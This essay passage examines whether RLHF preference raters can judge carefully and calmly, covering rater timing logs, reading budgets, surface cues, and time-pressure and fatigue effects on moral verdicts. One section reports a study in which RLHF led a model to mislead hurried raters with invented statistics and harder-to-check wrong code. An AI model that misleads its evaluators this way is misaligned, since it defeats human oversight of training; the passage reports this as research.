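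If many people do what Chris did, the recorded times will be too short. A manager who relied on them would conclude that the time allowed was enough, and perhaps that it could be cut again. Outsiders could not rely on the recorded times either, even if the companies published them.

### What logged times look like

Published logs are rare, so almost everything known about pace in commercial work comes from workers who chose to speak. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), an academic study, does report times for people comparing pairs of texts. Seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of short stories written by language models, with each story about 400 to 600 words long. They chose the better story on five qualities, such as empathy and narrative complexity, and then gave an overall preference.

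Annotators had seven days to finish, and the median time per pair was 5.2 minutes. Each pair required six choices, so they spent about 52 seconds per choice, including reading. A project can therefore give people several minutes for each pair and still collect more than one label a minute.

The fastest student took a median of 108 seconds per pair and the slowest took 418. The researchers kept the fastest student's choices, noting that the student was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace throughout, and that removing the choices changed the overall results by only about two to four percentage points.

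Each student received $100, or about $1.67 per pair. This works much like a piece rate, except that students couldn't earn more by doing extra pairs. The fastest student averaged 131 seconds a pair, so the job took a little over two hours and paid about $46 an hour. The slowest averaged around 418 seconds, and would have needed about seven hours and earned about $14 an hour. The researchers had picked this small group from 70 applicants, partly for their interest in the work, so the students may have cared less about the hourly rate than someone who needed the money for rent. A commercial rater who read as slowly as the slowest student would have a strong financial reason to speed up.

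## Whether a rater has time to examine both answers

Rawls requires a careful inquiry into the facts of a case before anyone judges it. For a rater, those facts begin with the text on the screen, and a rater who runs out of time before finishing it has hardly made a careful inquiry. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of which time limits are too short for reading both answers.

### A time budget for one comparison

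To examine a comparison properly, a rater has to read the prompt and both answers, check any claims that matter, and weigh one answer against the other:

time needed = words ÷ reading speed + checking time + weighing time

Suppose a rater has to read a 50-word prompt and two 500-word answers, or 1,050 words in all. At 240 words a minute, an assumed round figure for an adult reading silently in a first language, reading everything once takes about 4.4 minutes. A five-minute timer then leaves about 37 seconds for checking and deciding.

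The table applies the same prompt length and reading speed to answers of other lengths, with all times in minutes.

| Length of each answer | Time to read everything once | Left from a five-minute timer | Left from a three-minute timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 250 words | 2.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 500 words | 4.4 | 0.6 | None (1.4 short) |
| 800 words | 6.9 | None (1.9 short) | None (3.9 short) |

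These figures depend heavily on reading speed. At 200 words a minute, the 1,050 words take five and a quarter minutes, so the rater is still reading when the five-minute timer runs out. At 300 words a minute, they take three and a half minutes, which leaves a minute and a half on the timer. A rater who is working in a second language or judging answers about pension law probably reads slowly.

Logged times suggest that 240 words a minute is roughly right. The seven students who compared stories for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* read about 1,070 words per pair, plus a short premise, and took a median of 5.2 minutes. At 240 words a minute, reading the stories would take about four and a half minutes, leaving some 45 seconds for six choices. The log doesn't separate reading from choosing, so slower reading and faster choosing would give the same total.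 A five-minute timer would have interrupted at least half of the students' 420 comparisons, even though they had no facts to check.

A rater can sometimes compare two answers without reading both in full. Answers to the same prompt often overlap, so the second goes faster, and sometimes one sentence settles the matter. If an answer to a medical question opens with a lethal dose, the rater can stop there. But a rater who stops early because they have found nothing wrong so far doesn't know what the last paragraph contains. Raters usually can't tell whether a comparison needs a full reading without doing one, so the time budget is best taken as the time for one full reading.

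It is harder to allow enough time for checking. In the invented case of the man looking for his ex-wife, answer B explains that a court can pass on documents. If that is false where he lives, answer B may leave him with no lawful way to serve papers, which weakens the case for it. To find out, the rater has to search, open a page or two, and confirm that the rule applies in his country. This takes longer than 37 seconds, and Stackhouse's estimates for verifying one of Bard's answers were ten minutes or more. Imagining the ex-wife's interests also takes time, which no log would record separately from reading time.

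### What raters go by when they cannot check

A rater who can't check the answers still has to submit a label, and some features of an answer are visible within seconds. A long answer looks thorough, a numbered list looks organised, and a confident tone suggests the writer knows the subject. An answer can have any of these features whether or not it is right.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of tone. They had language models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides, instructing them to sound assertive and authoritative in some answers and cautious and uncertain in others. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer and another scored its overall quality, and neither group saw the instructions. The researchers checked 300 examples of each error type themselves to estimate how many errors there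 really were.

Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. By the researchers' count, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than answers written in the normal style, mainly because they were shorter and claimed less, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. Tone therefore misled the crowdworkers about which style had more errors.

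Complex language had a different effect. Answers with long words and technical terms contained fewer factual errors by the researchers' count, so complexity was a useful sign of accuracy, but the crowdworkers' error reports hardly varied with it. They were swayed by a misleading cue and made little use of a helpful one. (The researchers' own checks are not perfectly neutral, as they admit, since they knew what they were looking for.)

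In an earlier round with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues found that agreement between crowdworkers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request but only 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors. A refusal is obvious at once, while a factual error takes work to find. Refusals also lowered the quality scores more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered them much less. People may reward what they can see, or they may not much mind a mistake in a product description.

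Hosking and colleagues also showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though being off topic doesn't make an answer false or inconsistent. The researchers suspect that people decide early whether an answer is good and let that decision influence their other judgments of it. If so, the problem is likely to be worse for raters whose time limit allows little more than a first impression.

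The evidence on length is more limited. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. They attribute this to a wordy, chatty style, an explanation that combines length and tone. In the 2026 story comparisons, where every story was roughly 500 words long, longer stories had no clear advantage once the researchers analyzed each model family separately.

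The students did seem to respond to sentence length. The study compared reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, with models that lack this training. The shorter the reasoning model's sentences were relative to the other model's, the more students preferred its story, with a correlation of −0.59. Nearly all of this correlation came from pairs comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o. These two models differ in many ways, so the students may have liked something about GPT-5's writing other than its short sentences.

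None of this work compared hurried raters with unhurried ones, so we can only infer that haste makes people rely more on surface cues. The inference is fairly safe, because raters can notice a confident tone in a second but need minutes to check a claim, so a shorter time limit reduces checking first. If most hurried raters give a confident answer the benefit of the doubt, pooling their ratings won't remove the mistake.

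### Three minutes for a long passage

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave raters too little time to read everything. They recruited 35 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each item had a question about a passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. The rater had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

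The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model works with), or roughly 3,750 words by the usual rule of thumb. Reading that much at 240 words a minute would take more than 15 minutes. In three minutes, a rater could read about a fifth of the passage, or search it for a name or phrase but not have time to follow the argument.

The researchers also gave ten students of computer science or electronic engineering ten minutes each to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program on their own test cases. In both tasks, the raters judged a model's output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The table gives the results. The two rows for questions differ in the reward model used for training, one built for this task and the other fitted to people's general preferences between chatbot answers.

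| Task and limit | Raters' judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, three minutes, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, three minutes, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, ten minutes | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time on these questions. The raters did only somewhat better than that before RLHF, and did worse than that after RLHF with the task-specific reward model. The model's answers were hardly more correct after RLHF than before.

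The raters kept up their effort. On the questions, they used the full three minutes both before and after. On the programs, their average time rose from 540 to 558 seconds out of a possible 600, and they wrote slightly more tests. Low pay didn't force them to rush. They earned $3 for a correct judgment on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one, which is $30 to $60 an hour without breaks between items.

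The raters' comments show how the model misled them. In one case it supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and the rater accepted the answer because of them. The model also argued more consistently after RLHF. Before, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which a rater can notice without opening the passage. The wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests. One program passed all four of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in the full set, which has 34 per problem on average.

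These results don't measure the effect of haste, because Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit. People without a limit had settled the correct answers, so unhurried readers could evidently answer the questions. But each correct answer came from pooling the answers of three to five of those people, who had not just read a persuasive argument for the wrong one, so we don't know how many of the errors the timed raters would have caught with another ten minutes.

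These raters' hurried labels were not used to train the misleading model either. The task-specific reward model was trained on labels from evaluators who were told to do their best without a time limit. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers at their own pace, which can mean about a minute, according to Wen and colleagues. The reward for programs came from two simple tests and used no human labels. So the experiment shows that a model trained in a fairly ordinary way can mislead people who have three minutes, but not whether labels from such people would train a more misleading model.

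The tasks were also factual, and moral comparisons rarely have an answer key. But the results are still relevant to moral labels, because careful inquiry in Rawls's sense partly involves establishing the facts. A rater who believes a made-up statement about what a court will do is judging a different case from the real one.

### Where short limits did no harm

Some experiments have varied the time limit, and their results favour short limits. They studied relevance judgments, in which a person decides whether a document bears on a given topic. Researchers need tens of thousands of these judgments to test search systems, so they have good reason to ask how quickly people can make them.

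In *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), 60 participants judged either full documents or short summaries, with 15, 30 or 60 seconds for each. The 15-second limit made them faster without significantly reducing the quality of their judgments. A study of this size would probably have detected a large loss in quality but could easily have missed a small one. Participants found summaries with a 60-second limit the easiest and most pleasant of the six combinations, so raters may dislike a time limit even when it does no measurable harm to their labels.

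Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, found that crowdworkers' judgments came closer to those of expert editors with a time limit than without one. The crowdworkers did best with 25 to 30 seconds per document. Perhaps a timer keeps people from switching to another browser tab, or from talking themselves out of a sound first impression. Either benefit might well carry over to preference labels on easy items.

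In 30 seconds a person reads about 120 words at the speed assumed above, which is enough to finish only a very short document. That is often enough to judge relevance. One paragraph about rent control shows that an article is about housing, whatever the later paragraphs contain. Comparing two answers takes more reading because the rater has to rule out errors, and three accurate paragraphs about a medicine do not show that the fourth gives the right dose.

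Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, sped workers up much further, to the point where mistakes were expected. They corrected for these mistakes by randomising the order of items and modelling how long people take to respond. Suppose pictures appear in quick succession and a worker presses a key on seeing a dog. The press comes slightly late, when the next picture is already on the screen. If every worker sees the pictures in a different order, the late presses land on different wrong pictures, but each comes just after the same picture of a dog. A program that allows for the usual delay can identify the picture they meant. The method was often ten times as fast as an ordinary majority vote on tasks such as verifying images, judging whether words are similar and sorting texts by topic.

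*Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021) describes the same approach and explains when it is suitable. Responses have to be closed-ended, such as yes or no, so that a program can combine them. The approach also works better when missed items don't matter much. Someone collecting ten thousand articles about housing can miss a few thousand others, because there are plenty more to label, as long as the articles collected really are about housing.

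Preference labels are closed-ended, as the correction requires, but the correction works because late key presses scatter over different pictures. If a confident tone misleads most raters, their errors will favor the same answer, and the correction won't remove them. It also needs several people per item, and most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater. A project could imitate the housing collector and keep only the comparisons on which hurried raters agree, but it would then lose many of the difficult ones and, I suspect, much of the moral material it wanted human raters for.

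Short time limits seem harmless when the text is short and the deciding feature is easy to see, such as whether an answer refuses the request, whether it is in the right language, or which of two brief replies is more polite. They may be a problem when a rater compares two summaries of a landlord's letter. The summaries take a few seconds to read, but the rater can't tell whether they are accurate without reading the letter.

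### Fast raters and raters made to hurry

Comparing quick labels with slow ones can easily mislead a company that logs its raters' times, because the people who choose to work fast differ from those who don't.

Suppose an expert rater takes two minutes per item and is right 90% of the time (these numbers are invented). A careless rater also takes two minutes and is right 60% of the time. A third rater, careful but of ordinary ability, takes five minutes and is right 75% of the time. If all three label the same number of items, the two-minute labels and the five-minute labels are both right 75% of the time. If the company concludes from its log that time makes no difference and imposes a two-minute limit, the careful rater's accuracy may well drop to the careless rater's level.

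Difficult items take longer to label and produce more mistakes, so slow labels can look worse than quick ones even if every rater benefits from extra time.

A log can establish little about one person, as the fastest student in the story study shows. This student took a median of 108 seconds for about 1,070 words, which is nearly 600 words a minute if the student read everything and spent no time choosing. The researchers kept the student's choices partly because leaving them out made little difference. The latest version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports a difference of 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, down from two to four points in an earlier version. Leaving out one of the slower students moved the results by as much as 4.1 points.

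This shows that the fast student did not distort the averages, which is what the researchers needed to know, but not that the student read carefully. A student who tossed a coin for every pair would have passed the same test. Across all seven students, 55.2% of the overall preferences went to the reasoning model's story, and if one of the seven had tossed coins, leaving that person out would have moved the figure by only about 0.9 points.

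The student almost certainly wasn't choosing at random. This student preferred GPT-5's story to GPT-4o's in 16 of one set of 20 pairs, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But someone who glanced at each pair and picked the story with shorter sentences could have produced the same record, since GPT-5's sentences were six or seven words shorter on average. It is at least as likely that the student was a skilled reader who really preferred GPT-5's stories. There is no answer key to show which explanation is right, and the students agreed with one another only 53.8% of the time, which is too close to chance for their agreement to serve as one.

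Researchers can measure the effect of a time limit only if they assign it. If they randomly give some raters three minutes and others ten, both groups will have about the same number of experts, careless raters, hard items and easy items. The relevance studies compared limits set by the researchers. The story study had no limit per pair, and Wen and colleagues used a single limit for each task. None of these studies varied the limit on a choice between two chatbot answers, which is the case that matters most here.

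### Setting an allowance from measured times

A project can measure its own raters without waiting for that research. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) apply the practices of survey research to labelling. They advise trying out a task with a few people first, and recording how long each item takes, how often people revise a response, and how confident they are.

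The trial should run without a timer and on hourly pay, or the project will only measure how fast its own incentives make people work. Raters also need to feel safe working slowly, or some will hide part of their time as Chris did. The trial should also use the final layout of the task. Eckman and colleagues present an experiment in which the share of offensive-language labels ranged from 52% to 59% across five designs of the labelling task, and design can plausibly change how long people take as well.

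The project can use the trial to estimate how fast its raters read this kind of material, then set the allowance by the length of each item instead of using one figure for all. It should not use the median speed, since half the raters are slower than that. In the story study, the slowest student's median time was almost four times the fastest one's. Suppose, using invented figures, that most raters in a trial read at least 200 words a minute, checking typically takes three minutes, and weighing the answers takes one. The comparison with 1,050 words then needs about nine and a quarter minutes, and one with 250 words and nothing to look up needs a little over two.

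An employer who finds nine minutes too expensive might try to reduce the reading instead. Summaries saved time in the relevance experiment, but a summary of a chatbot's answer would hide its style and might omit a dangerous sentence. The employer could also show raters one answer at a time and ask for a score. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared this format with asking raters to choose between two answers. They had 33 people on a graduate computer science course label 720 pairs of answers, half chosen to test helpfulness and half harmlessness. Two people judged each pair in both formats, at different times. They agreed 59% of the time when they chose directly and 54% when the researchers inferred their preferences from the scores. After a correction for chance agreement, the two formats were almost level.

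A rater scoring one 500-word answer reads 550 words including the prompt, which takes 2.3 minutes and leaves 2.7 minutes of a five-minute timer for checking. The rater also doesn't have to keep the first answer in mind while reading the second, but reads slightly more in total because the prompt has to be read twice. The rater has extra time for checking because the employer pays for two five-minute items instead of one, and loses it if the employer halves the timer. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the same person expressed the same preference in separate scoring and direct comparison only 60% of the time, so the two formats are not interchangeable.

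The time needed for checking is the hardest part to estimate, because a trial shows only how long raters spent checking, not how long they needed. A project could estimate it by planting errors. For example, it could include a false statement in some copies of answer B about what the court will do for the man. It could then randomly assign raters five or ten minutes and pay them the same hourly rate whether or not they notice the error. If the ten-minute group catches the error much more often, five minutes is too short for items like that one. If both groups usually miss it, the raters may need better instructions or access to a lawyer more than they need extra time.

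## Whether a rater can judge calmly

A rater who has read both answers and checked the doubtful claims may still be in a poor state to judge them. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls sets aside judgments that people make when they are upset or frightened. Haste, fatigue and distress can each disturb a rater's calm, and they need different remedies. A longer time limit can help a rater who has 40 seconds left on the timer, but it does little for one who has spent the morning reading descriptions of torture and may need a counsellor.

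### Moral verdicts against the clock

Most experiments on hurried moral judgment use sacrificial dilemmas, which are invented cases where someone can save several people by harming one. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless you divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger in front of it. Psychologists call accepting the sacrifice a utilitarian answer, because it is based on the number of lives saved, and refusing it a deontological answer, because it is based on a duty not to harm.

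These dilemmas are short and state all the relevant facts, so they test calm fairly well. Someone who answers differently in a hurry has probably judged the case differently, whereas a hurried rater comparing two long chatbot answers may have missed a paragraph.

The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that people refuse such sacrifices out of a quick emotional reaction, which takes slower, more effortful thought to override. If so, hurried or distracted people should give fewer utilitarian answers. In *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2007) had 82 people search for digits while they judged dilemmas. The search didn't change their answers, but it slowed the utilitarian ones by about three quarters of a second without slowing the others. Greene and his co-authors took the delay as support for the theory.

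Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, came closer to the conditions of a timed rater. In one experiment they gave people either a short or a long time to answer, and in the other they told people either to answer quickly or to deliberate. Faster answers were more often deontological, but only in dilemmas like the footbridge, where someone has to use physical force on the victim and the victim's death is the means of saving the others.

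The two experiments had 67 and 80 participants. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) recruited 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States for *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*. Half had to answer each of four dilemmas within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait 35 seconds before answering. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time and the delayed group 45.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the true effect of the time limit could be between a decrease of about one percentage point and an increase of about seven.

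The 35-second limit was tight but not extreme. The English version of the switch dilemma has 113 words, which take about 28 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so the hurried group had about seven seconds to decide. However, people in the other group could answer as soon as their wait ended, and anyone who did had hardly more time than the hurried group. The researchers confirmed in a separate test that time pressure made people worse at choosing between two bowls of jellybeans. That test had a seven-second limit, so it doesn't show that a 35-second limit prevents people from reflecting on a dilemma.

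The results for individual dilemmas don't fit Greene's prediction either. Of the participants who were hurried, 25% said it was right to push the stranger off the footbridge, compared with 15% of those who had to wait. Careless participants answering at random would move the share saying yes toward 50%. That might explain the footbridge result, but not the switch dilemma, where the share who would divert the trolley was 59% among those who had to wait and 66% among the hurried.

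Some of the confusion may arise because the utilitarian answer in these dilemmas requires taking action. The lecture notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* describe experiments by Gawronski and colleagues that separated the two. Mental load did not change people's sensitivity to consequences, but it made them more inclined to do nothing. Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, found something close to the opposite. They asked 102 students whether they would press a joystick to divert a trolley, and whether they would stop a friend from pressing it. Students who had to remember a hard pattern of dots were more willing to press the joystick themselves than students who had an easy one, but the load did not affect whether they would let the friend press it.

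If cognitive load makes people prefer inaction, distracted raters might favour answers that decline a request, such as the one that refuses to help the man find his ex-wife. If Zheng and colleagues are right, distracted raters might instead favour answers that comply. The analogy between inaction and refusal is loose, though, because raters take the same action, choosing a label, whichever answer they prefer.

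| Experiment | Participants | Source of pressure | Effect on utilitarian answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greene and colleagues | 82 | Searching for digits while judging | No significant change |
| Suter and Hertwig | 67 and 80 | A short time limit; an instruction to be quick | Fewer, in dilemmas like the footbridge |
| Tinghög and colleagues, time | 1,102 | 35 seconds per dilemma | 48.6%, against 45.3% after a delay (not significant) |
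| Tinghög and colleagues, load | 311 | Ignoring words during a video; for some, also remembering seven digits | 46.0%, against 50.7% without load (not significant) |
| Zheng and colleagues | 102 | Remembering a pattern of dots | More when the sacrifice required action; no change when it required inaction |

In a meta-analysis of 68 studies with about 14,000 participants, people with the time or encouragement to reflect gave slightly more utilitarian answers than people who were hurried, distracted or tired. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, or two to three percentage points on a question that divides people evenly, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. Small studies with the opposite result seem to be missing from the published record, and correcting for this brings the estimate to about zero. Time limits on their own had no reliable effect.

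This is not quite enough to dismiss the effect, because in the studies where researchers confirmed that they had actually hurried or distracted people, there was a statistically significant difference of 0.11 standard deviations, or four to five percentage points. The results also varied much more than chance would explain. Haste may well affect judgments about some dilemmas, or by some groups of people, and not others, but nobody has found a pattern reliable enough to predict which way a hurried rater's moral verdicts would shift.

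### Whether people change their minds

An average can stay the same while many individual verdicts change. Suppose 100 people judge in a hurry whether a sacrifice is acceptable, and 50 accept it. If, after more thought, ten of those 50 would refuse it and ten of the others would accept it, the total would still be 50, but a fifth of the verdicts would have changed. For a reward model, these changes would be random errors, which tend to cancel when developers pool many labels, but the affected verdicts would still be poor evidence of what those people think.

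Guessing can also go unnoticed in the figures. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) point out in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that an even split in a trolley dilemma could come from people answering at random, although researchers would normally count half of them as utilitarian reasoners and half as deontological ones. If a hurried group stopped thinking altogether, their answers could look much like those of a thoughtful group divided on the question.

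To address this, Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The intuitive greater good*, ran four studies in which participants answered a dilemma twice, first under time pressure while doing a memory task, and then with no time limit or memory task. According to *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, the great majority of people who gave a utilitarian answer after reflection had already given it under time pressure. Some switched from refusing the sacrifice to accepting it, the change that Greene's theory predicts, but Bago and De Neys call such corrections "the exception rather than the rule".

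This is the most direct evidence that a quick moral verdict often survives further thought. It may make verdicts look slightly more stable than they are, since people who have just given an answer may repeat it to seem consistent or because they see no reason to reconsider. A better test would be to have raters judge the same item again a week later, after they had forgotten their first answer.

Hurried people don't seem to overlook the moral difficulty either. *Dual processes and moral conflict* (Białek and De Neys, 2017) found that mental load did not reduce people's sense of conflict between the two answers, even when they chose the deontological one. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene has since accepted that these dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one, and he says that his theory gets much right but needs revision.

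How people use extra time may matter more than how much of it they have. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that people who thought about the reasons for their choices paid more attention to whether an action would break a moral rule. An employer who doubled the time limit without asking for reasons might therefore see no difference. But asking for reasons might encourage raters to apply principles consciously, which is a drawback on Rawls's 1951 account.

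### Verdicts that fit the facts less closely

Trolley dilemmas are an odd test of considered judgment, since Rawls wanted real and familiar cases. Few raters have had to decide whether to push someone off a bridge, and they are more likely to have faced a choice about how to treat someone who let them down.

*Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* describes an experiment closer to that. Participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate, and each is tempted to exploit the other. They could then punish their partner. Under time pressure, they were less likely to engage in what the researchers call moral punishment, in which a player who cooperated punishes a partner who didn't. They were more likely to punish partners who had cooperated, and to punish regardless of what had happened in the game.

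The hurried players' verdicts depended less on what their partners had done. The overall punishment rate might not show this, because a fall in deserved punishments can offset a rise in undeserved ones. If something similar happens in annotation, a hurried rater would become worse at telling which requests call for caution, though their overall rate of choosing cautious answers might not change. They might, for example, treat a man who wants his ex-wife's address the same as someone looking for an old school friend.

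Haste therefore seems to threaten careful inquiry more than calm. Once people have the facts, a limit of around half a minute does not reliably push their moral verdicts in one direction. But a rater who needs most of the time limit to read two long answers never reaches that point.

### Tired raters

Fatigue builds up over a shift, so it can affect even a rater who has plenty of time for each item. Experimenters have tried to tire people before asking for moral judgments, for example with demanding mental tasks, lost sleep or hard exercise. In the meta-analysis, these experiments, grouped with experiments on stress, showed a somewhat larger average effect than experiments that only distracted people, but it was still not reliably different from zero.

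These studies are often very small. *It's Harder to Push, When I Have to Push Hard* reports an experiment on intense cycling in which 32 men judged eight dilemmas. They rated how permissible each sacrifice was on a nine-point scale and said whether they would go through with it. The exertion changed both their ratings and their decisions. But a rater at the end of a shift is tired from reading rather than cycling, and may also be bored, so the result is at best suggestive.

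A sleep study shows how hard it is to recognise fatigue in a record of judgments. In *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, people judged dilemmas in two sessions. In the second, they answered faster and rated the sacrifices as less acceptable. The change was much the same in every group, although the groups differed in their daytime sleep, so fatigue may not explain it. People may have sped up because the task had become familiar, and become stricter because they had thought about the earlier cases in the meantime. A manager who saw the same pattern in a labelling log might conclude that the raters were tired and rushing.

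To measure drift in preference labels, a project would have to show the same items to raters at different points in a shift. Suppose it randomly assigns 200 raters to judge the request for the ex-wife's address, half in their first hour and half in their fourth. In the first-hour group, 60% choose the answer that refuses to locate her, compared with 50% in the fourth-hour group (invented numbers). With 100 raters in each group, that ten-point gap could be chance, but with 1,000 in each it would be strong evidence that position in the shift affects the label.

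Random item order is essential to this comparison. If a project puts its easiest items first, the later labels will be slower and less consistent even when nobody is tired. The project would also have to allow for raters who leave early, because those still working in the fourth hour may be the ones who find the job least tiring or most need the money. It could do this by comparing each rater's late labels with their own early labels on similar items.

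Random order also limits the effect of fatigue. Even if tired raters lean towards shorter or more permissive answers, each item gets a mixture of verdicts from fresh and tired raters. The pooled labels would still contain the lean, but it would be spread across topics instead of concentrated in one. A company that sends all its medical comparisons to the evening shift loses this protection.

Ratings may also drift across a shift for reasons other than fatigue. Raters learn the guidelines, get used to the models' style, and compare each answer with those they have just read. A rater who has seen ten reckless answers in a row may find the eleventh fairly responsible. Comparing ratings from before and after a rest is one way to separate these causes, because fatigue should ease while anything the rater has learned should mostly remain.

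### Violent text and insecure work

Unlike fatigue, distress can come from the content of a single item. To train a model to refuse requests for help with abuse, a company usually needs somebody to read such requests and the answers to them. Short-term stress seems able to change moral judgments. Tinghög and colleagues describe an experiment by Youssef and colleagues in which 65 people took part in a standard stress test, which typically involves giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic in front of an unresponsive panel. Those under stress gave fewer utilitarian answers in dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, but stress had no effect in other dilemmas.

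An unpleasant speech is mild and brief compared with months of reading violent text. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, review research and journalism on long-term strain in data work. They list repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, high daily volumes, little mental health support, insecure contracts, and pressure to keep working while distressed.

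As they acknowledge, this evidence comes mainly from content moderation, where workers decide what a platform should remove, and safety labelling, where they mark text as harmful or against policy. There is little direct evidence about people who rank model answers. It would be a mistake to apply figures on trauma among moderators to raters who spend most of their day comparing recipes and cover letters.

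Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest two ways the strain could still affect preference labels. Contractors may move the same people between safety labelling and ranking, so that a worker who spent Monday on violent material compares chatbot answers on Tuesday while still affected by it. Ranking can itself be distressing when prompts concern suicide, abuse or violence. In the first case, a rater's labels should depend on earlier assignments, and in the second they should change during a session as difficult prompts accumulate. But the public record doesn't show how many people do both jobs, so no one outside the companies can tell how common the first problem is.

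Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also predict which way the labels would shift. Suppose a user writes that she has lost her job and feels worthless (an invented example). Answer A comforts her at length and agrees with everything she says about her employer. Answer B acknowledges the blow in a sentence, then suggests someone she could talk to and a practical first step. They expect raters under long strain to favour answers like A, which offer immediate and unconditional validation, because people in distress look for closeness and reassurance themselves. If many raters were in the same state, their labels would shift in the same direction, and pooling them would not remove the shift.

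The prediction is reasonable but untested, and a different one is just as easy to argue for. Someone who reads about violence all day might become numb to it and see less harm in answers that would have shocked them a month earlier. Or they might become more alert to danger and choose the most cautious answer every time. A project that corrected its labels for the wrong effect would make them worse.

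A chatbot's warmth is also poor evidence that its raters were distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that a company may have trained its model to be warm on purpose, and that users may read emotion into a model's answers. Their most direct test is to check whether a rater's preference for validating answers grows with the time they have spent on disturbing content. The test requires the companies' records of who labelled what and when. Even with the records, someone would have to separate the effect of exposure from changes in the mix of tasks, since a rater who gets more prompts about grief will probably choose more comforting answers for good reasons.

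Fear of losing work is better documented among people who rate chatbots. The accounts of lockouts and threatened dismissals show that some of Google's raters work in fear, but not that the fear changes which answer they choose. Most of the fear in these accounts is about speed, so its most likely effect is to make raters hurry. It could also occupy their attention, much as the digits and dot patterns did in the experiments, but those had no consistent effect on moral verdicts.

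### How much pressure counts as duress

Neither a five-minute timer nor ordinary afternoon tiredness is the strong duress that Rawls had in mind in 1951. If they were, most judgments people make at work would not deserve trust, including those of the judges and referees Rawls later used as examples.

Some annotation work could meet the description. A rater who has just read a detailed account of a child's abuse, and has to judge the next item immediately to keep the job, is under strong emotional pressure by any ordinary standard. The case for excluding that rater's label doesn't depend on measuring how far distress shifts moral verdicts. Rawls offered no such measurement, and seems to have thought it obvious that people in great distress judge badly.

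The 1971 wording excludes more judgments, because a person can be upset or frightened without being under duress. A single mother who has heard that half her team will be cut by Friday is plausibly frightened, even while comparing two summaries of a landlord's letter. Her fear probably makes little difference to that comparison. It might matter more when she judges the request from the man looking for his ex-wife, because someone preoccupied with her own trouble has less attention for imagining another woman's.

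Neither passage covers ordinary haste or fatigue well. Both fit better under Rawls's presumption that the person judging has the ability and the opportunity to reach a correct decision, since a tired rater temporarily lacks some of the ability and a hurried one lacks the opportunity. Whether a rater meets this condition is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the item. Half an hour of tiredness may not affect a choice between two polite replies, but it could make a rater skip the sentence in which an answer explains how to trace someone who is hiding.

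### Breaks and session limits

Rest is the obvious remedy for fatigue, but preference datasets seldom allow anyone to test whether it works. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that direct records of breaks, workload and time on task are usually unavailable. Timestamps can reveal gaps between labels, but a gap may be a rest, a phone call, a dispute with a manager, or work that the rater has hidden, as Chris did.

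In the moral-judgment experiments described above, the nearest thing to a break was daytime sleep. *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices* found strong evidence that the sleep groups did not differ in their moral judgments, although sleep did affect how people felt about the dilemmas. A rest might therefore make the work more bearable without changing the labels. That would still be worth having, but an employer who paid for breaks to get better labels would not get them. The study can't settle this for raters, since its participants had not just finished a long shift of comparisons.

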